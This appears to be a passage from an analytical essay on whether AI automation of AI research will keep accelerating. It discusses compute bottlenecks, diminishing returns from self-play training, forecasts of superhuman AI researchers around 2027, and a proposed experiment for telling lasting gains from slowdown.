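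Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the speed-up but doubts that AI labour caused it should put more weight on the third stage, unless other inputs also grew faster. The best reply is that this exception may apply. If Anthropic sped up because it began using large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, the gain may have happened only once, in which case it would be weak evidence about any of the three stages. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

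### Whether compute for experiments sets the limit

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. A million AI researchers who share the same chips can have more ideas, but they can't test them all. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. One common formula, with equal weights on labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$, is

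$$\text{research speed} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The lower $\rho$ is, the worse labour is at replacing compute. At $\rho = 0$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{LC}$, which is close to Redwood Research's version. The table shows how much faster research goes when labour speeds up and compute stays the same.

| Speed-up in labour | $\rho = -1$ | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = 0$ |
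|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case of $\rho = -0.2$, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. We can't tell from Anthropic's recent pace whether this limit exists, because the table shows that a tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect with or without it.

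*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to the growth model. If labour is a poor substitute for compute ($\rho$ below zero), research effort has an upper limit, and software progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find. At $\rho = 0$, only labour's share of $a$ counts. With Redwood Research's figure of 0.55 for that share, the accelerating case from the growth model has an effective $a$ of 0.385. That is below its $b$ of 0.54, so progress would slow down.

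The strongest objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments the same chips can run, then all of $a$ counts again and progress accelerates. But this works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs, useful experiments grow as those runs do, and Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency gains then don't remove the bottleneck.

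It isn't clear how large experiments need to be. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better AI may let them extrapolate more. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when trained with a lot of compute, so small tests could miss the most valuable ideas. According to Davidson, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next year, though METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the details.

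Time and data could also slow the research loop. The largest training runs take months, which limits how often developers can build a new base model, although they can improve an existing one through further post-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI researchers would get around the data limit by inventing learning methods that need far fewer examples. Such methods would ease several of the shortages that limit today's training loops, but nobody has one yet.

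### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects the long-run trend to be closer to linear than exponential. He calls this lossy self-improvement, because friction reduces the gains from each cycle.

His first reason is that AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's loss, but developers have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Most of the difficulty in post-training also lies in the last few per cent of performance. In his earlier essay he cites *Tülu 3*, in which a small synthetic dataset for following instructions unexpectedly improved maths and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that no one could have reached by optimising a single score.

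Lambert also expects falling returns from running more agents in parallel. Similar models tend to have similar ideas, and a researcher who can direct three or four agents well may struggle to find useful work for 300. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that AI can do research autonomously and still face diminishing returns, so developers would spend on agents first and then on people. This fits METR's finding that agents often do better than people on small budgets but run out of improvements sooner. People will also still decide how to divide billions of dollars' worth of compute, though Lambert thinks this will slow progress only a little.

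People who expect acceleration can answer that most of these frictions exist because AI is still worse than the best researchers. The reader who replied to Lambert's earlier essay pointed out that the *AI 2027* scenario predicts its largest speed-ups only after AI can do all of AI research, including the messy work with data. Such an AI would not need a person to think of 300 tasks. Anthropic also argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

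Evidence from Anthropic since Lambert wrote in March 2026 counts against a prediction of merely linear progress. But his argument about parallel agents still holds in part, because a thousand similar agents are worth much less than one researcher working a thousand times as fast. The fast pace of 2026 also fits his view in the short term, since he expected that year to feel like a huge step.

### Forecasts that depend on the research loop

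The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has repeatedly changed its forecasts as evidence on AI research has come in. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment implied progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also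 give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. One of the simpler methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still gives a date by the end of 2027. That forecast depends less on whether the loop keeps speeding up than on whether the recent pace was estimated correctly and will last. The group says METR's assessment is its largest single source of evidence, so if METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates are probably too early.

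Other forecasters also expect rapid progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain. Anthropic considers it possible that AI progress follows an S-curve that is about to flatten, but thinks this unlikely because none of its measures has started to flatten yet.

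Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating, but he expects automation to make it much faster either way. In the growth model with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, if automation suddenly makes research effort ten times as large, progress becomes five times as fast, then slows with each doubling of software efficiency. By the time progress is back to its old pace, efficiency has doubled nearly eight times, in about the time that four doublings used to take. Several years of unusually fast gains are therefore possible even if the research loop has diminishing returns.

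## Observations that would tell continued gains from diminishing returns

Rapid improvement at programming won't by itself show whether AI models can keep learning from their own output. The training loop might still be working, or researchers might be making up for its shrinking gains in other ways. Three hypotheses cover most of the disagreement. They concern how much better a model gets at new programming tasks when the training loop uses ten times as much compute, while the base model, the method and the supply of human-made problems stay fixed.

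- **Lasting loop:** on a frontier base model, each of the next two tenfold increases brings at least three-quarters of the gain from the one before.
- **Renewal:** each tenfold increase brings less than half the gain from the one before, but new methods and better base models keep the 50% time horizon doubling at least every six months until the end of 2028.
- **Slowdown:** the loop's gains shrink just as fast, and the time horizon takes more than a year to double over the same period, although developers increase compute as quickly as before.

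The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and the truth could fall between them, but future results could prove any of the three wrong. For comparison, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026.

A loop that regularly needs outside help counts as renewal here. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in a coding experiment that self-play keeps improving a model only if each round gives it more to learn than the last. They propose remedies including a larger model, more computation per answer, and new tasks from outside. If those changes are necessary, a fixed loop won't keep improving the model on its own.

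### Why overall progress can't separate the first two hypotheses

Suppose the best model gains 20 points a year on some scale. The invented figures below show two ways in which that could happen.

| Year | Total gain | Lasting loop: from the loop | From everything else | Renewal: from the loop | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
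| 3 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 18.5 |

An outsider who sees only the total can't tell the two cases apart. The same is true of OpenAI's record, since its better base models in 2026 may or may not have offset fading gains from post-training.

Real contributions also don't simply add together, because a better base model can learn more from the same loop. Separating the two hypotheses requires measurements in which only one thing changes.

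### Eight observations

| Observation | Lasting loop predicts | Renewal predicts | Slowdown predicts | Known now | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of one method on successive base models | No ceiling within reach | A higher ceiling on each better model | Ceilings close together | Higher on better base models in small chess experiments | Developers |
| Gain per tenfold compute, method fixed | Nearly constant | Shrinks until the method or base model changes | Shrinks, and changes help little | Shrinks in the longest public run, on an 8B model | Developers |
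| Results without human-made problems | Gains continue | Gains fade until people add material or methods | Gains fade, and additions help little | Good results in short runs | Academics for small models, developers for large ones |
| Pass@k at large k, before and after training | Rises during training | Rises mainly with better base models | Stops rising | Mixed | Anyone for open models, developers for the rest |
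| Share of generated problems that give signal | Steady, with new skills | Falls, then recovers after a change | Falls and stays low | 21% in one test of a 30B model | Developers |
| Transfer to unfamiliar codebases and longer tasks | Keeps pace with familiar tasks | Improves mainly after a change | Stops improving | Uneven | Developers, outside evaluators, owners of private code |
| Programming against skills that are hard to check | Programming pulls ahead | Both improve | Both slow down | Clearest gains where checking is easy | Outside evaluators and developers |
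| Spending on human-made data per unit of progress | Falls towards zero | Stays substantial | Rises sharply | No usable series | Developers and their suppliers |

The best public evidence on the first two rows comes from chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, who applied the same reinforcement learning method to models with different amounts of pretraining. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough to estimate a ceiling. In those runs, the ceiling was higher for models with lower pretraining loss, as renewal predicts. This is weak evidence about frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and write programs instead of chess moves.

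Frontier developers apply reinforcement learning to every new base model, but they usually change the method at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the training loop's contribution. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to share measures with OpenAI and others, including overall capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These disclosures may not help much, because none of these measures isolates the training loop's contribution either.

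It can also be hard to tell whether a new method raises a model's performance ceiling or mostly helps the model approach it faster. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) puts better data and verifiers in the first group and higher numerical precision in the second. But higher precision also raised the ceiling of one recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested, so only a long run can show which effect a change has had.

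Results from training without human-made problems look promising for a lasting loop, but most runs are short. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that two earlier self-play systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round and then declined. J-Zero, which also trains the model that judges the answers, improved through all ten rounds. It gained 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 points on tests without them. Ten rounds of gains fit a lasting loop, but researchers had to invent a new method to get past the second round, which fits renewal.

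The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that poor filtering of the training data can cause a collapse. So if a run without human-made problems collapses, the model hasn't necessarily run out of things to learn.

The chess experiments' pass@k results also fit renewal better. In the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it. But 16 attempts is a small number for this purpose, and the *Primer* lists several studies that reached more favourable conclusions by training for longer, adding solutions from outside the model or changing what counts as success.

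The share of problems that give a training signal is easy to mismeasure because it depends on the number of attempts at each problem and changes as the model learns. When Liang and colleagues chose practice problems before a round of fine-tuning instead of after it, they missed 42% of the problems that had become suitable by the end of the round.

Even a steady share can be misleading. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play systems whose problems look varied within each round but repeat the same types across rounds, or require the same reasoning in different words. A developer should therefore count both the useful problems and the distinct skills they exercise.

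Wei and colleagues trained a self-play model on faults specified only by tests, yet it improved at repairing faults described in ordinary language. The improvement transferred to a different format, though both kinds of task involve repairing public software. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, self-play without a teacher raised the score on command-line tasks by 2.1 points, not much more than the variation between evaluation runs.

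Comparing skills is a weaker test of the hypotheses than it appears. If training on its own output keeps improving a model, the gains should be largest where answers are easy to check, but J-Zero gained at least as much on tests without checkable answers. Even easily checked skills can improve at different rates. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. A gap between programming and another skill may just reflect where a developer has concentrated its training.

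Spending on human-made data would be among the most useful figures and is among the hardest to obtain. Yang and colleagues write that the cost of adding to large human-labelled datasets rises rapidly, but they don't report spending per unit of progress. A useful series would divide each year's spending on human-written programming problems, solutions and tests by the number of times the time horizon doubled that year. Total payments to data suppliers wouldn't be enough, since they also cover medicine, law and other fields. The series would also have to include work by the developer's own staff, or spending could appear to fall just because the developer had moved the work in-house.

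### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

The most informative experiment would vary only the strength of the base model and the source of the training problems.

1. Choose two base models of the same size, one much better than the other at predicting unseen code. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so it is a reasonable basis for the choice. Neither model should have had any reinforcement learning.
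2. Fix the training method, the number of attempts per problem and the maximum answer length in advance. The rule for rewarding the problem-setter must be fixed too, because *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows that self-play systems reward setters in different ways, each with its own bias.
3. Train one copy of each base model on problems and tests that it generates itself, and another on human-made ones. Use the same software projects for both, and don't let a stronger model write, solve, filter or judge anything.
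4. Give all four copies equal compute. For the self-generated data, this includes the compute spent on making problems and on discarding the bad ones.
5. Continue over at least a hundredfold range of compute, because early results can't reveal the ceiling. Repeat each run three times to measure the effect of chance.
6. Test the models on new private tasks from unfamiliar codebases, with the same budget for every attempt. Some tasks should take a person weeks, and some should have no best possible answer, such as making a program faster. Experienced maintainers should also review a sample without knowing which model wrote it.
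7. Once the curves bend, switch every copy to the best newer method and see whether the gains resume.

Whether gains appear to diminish depends on the tests as well as the training. Shen and colleagues found that when stronger models neared the maximum score on easy tests, their estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute shrank. On such a test, the better base model would seem to learn less even if it were learning more.

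| Result | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| With self-generated problems, both base models gain nearly as much from the last tenfold increase as from the one before | Lasting loop |
| The curves bend, but the better base model levels off much higher, or the new method restarts the gains | Renewal |
| The curves bend at similar levels, and the new method adds little | Slowdown |
| The curves bend only with self-generated problems | Renewal, as long as people can keep supplying problems |

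One more number would show whether synthetic data loses value as models get stronger. If $S$ is a model's gain from self-generated problems and $H$ its gain from human-made ones, the number is

$$D = (S_{\text{strong}} - H_{\text{strong}}) - (S_{\text{weak}} - H_{\text{weak}})$$

Suppose the weaker model's time horizon grows by 0.9 doublings with self-generated problems and 0.8 with human-made ones, while the stronger model's grows by 0.5 and 0.7. Then $D$ is −0.3. The stronger model gains less from both sources, but the drop is larger for self-generated problems. If $D$ were near zero, any slowdown would affect both kinds of data about equally, so it wouldn't be specific to synthetic data.

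Several published studies have used parts of this design. Shen and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the base model, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. But they used only existing problems, so they couldn't compare self-generated problems with human-made ones.

Wei and colleagues made that comparison and found that self-generated faults did better, but they used only one base model and a short run. $D$ would measure whether this advantage grows or shrinks with a stronger model.

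Patel and Han used a similar crossed design for pretraining. Their models had trained on different data, so they couldn't compare them by pretraining loss and instead tested the models' skills after training. This made the results noisier, so they repeated runs. The experiment proposed here would face the same problem.

Academics could afford a small version of the experiment. Twelve runs of 100,000 GPU-hours each, the size of the largest 8B run by Khatri and colleagues, would cost about $3.6 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. But 8B models aren't among the strongest programmers, so we still wouldn't know whether frontier models would keep improving. Frontier developers have the base models to run the larger version. Even then, no single experiment could prove a lasting slowdown, because an untried method might restart the gains.

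### How much a flat score should change a forecast

An illustrative calculation shows why a flat score on a saturated test says little. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to slowdown and 70% to continued fast progress, whatever its source. The best score on an old programming test then stays at 94% for a year. The forecaster thinks this had a 95% chance of happening under slowdown and an 80% chance under fast progress, since the few remaining tasks are mostly broken. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of slowdown:

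$$\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.80}\approx 0.34$$

The forecast rises only from 30% to 34%. A flat score on a new test with plenty of solvable tasks left might have only a 10% chance under fast progress. Replacing 0.80 with 0.10 in the formula would raise the forecast to 80%.

Five similar old tests have flat scores for the same reason, so the last four scores add almost no evidence of a slowdown beyond the first. A forecaster who updated on each score as much as on the first would put the probability of a slowdown too high, at 50%.

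By the same rule, rapid overall progress can't help the forecaster choose between a lasting loop and renewal. If both hypotheses make it equally likely, observing it doesn't change their relative odds.

### Common misreadings

**A jump from a larger model.** A developer may gain a year's worth of points at once by releasing a much larger model, even if its training loop works no better than before. Progress within one family of models can mislead too. dprkay fitted Anthropic's Opus models separately and found a rise of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake Mythos. dprkay suspects the Opus models were partly catching up by learning from Mythos.

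If a company replaces an easy test with a hard one, its scores fall even when its models improve. A new version with clearer instructions can raise scores without any improvement in the models. Indexes that combine many tests reduce this problem, but dprkay suggests that their trends may be straighter than the underlying progress, because people design new tests in response to what models can do and developers train models in response to the tests. Running old and new models on the same new tasks avoids most of these problems.

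**More attempts or more computation per task.** A model that solves 30% of tasks on one attempt will solve 76% within four independent attempts. If a developer reports the first figure one year and the second the next, the model may not have improved. Longer answers can have a similar effect. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how quickly the cost per task and the time horizon double. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost per task every eight, the cost of an hour's worth of human work halves in eight months. If the cost per task doubles every two months, the cost of that hour's work quadruples over the same period, and developers can't sustain that for long.

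**A stronger teacher.** A system can look self-improving when some of its data comes from a better model. Liang and colleagues tested a version of self-play without a teacher, but even that began with warm-up training on attempts by Kimi K3, another company's model. The student's score on software repairs rose by 0.5 points in the warm-up and by 0.9 over the next two rounds of self-play. To rule out help from a stronger model, a reader needs to know which models wrote the problems, solutions and tests, and which decided what to keep.
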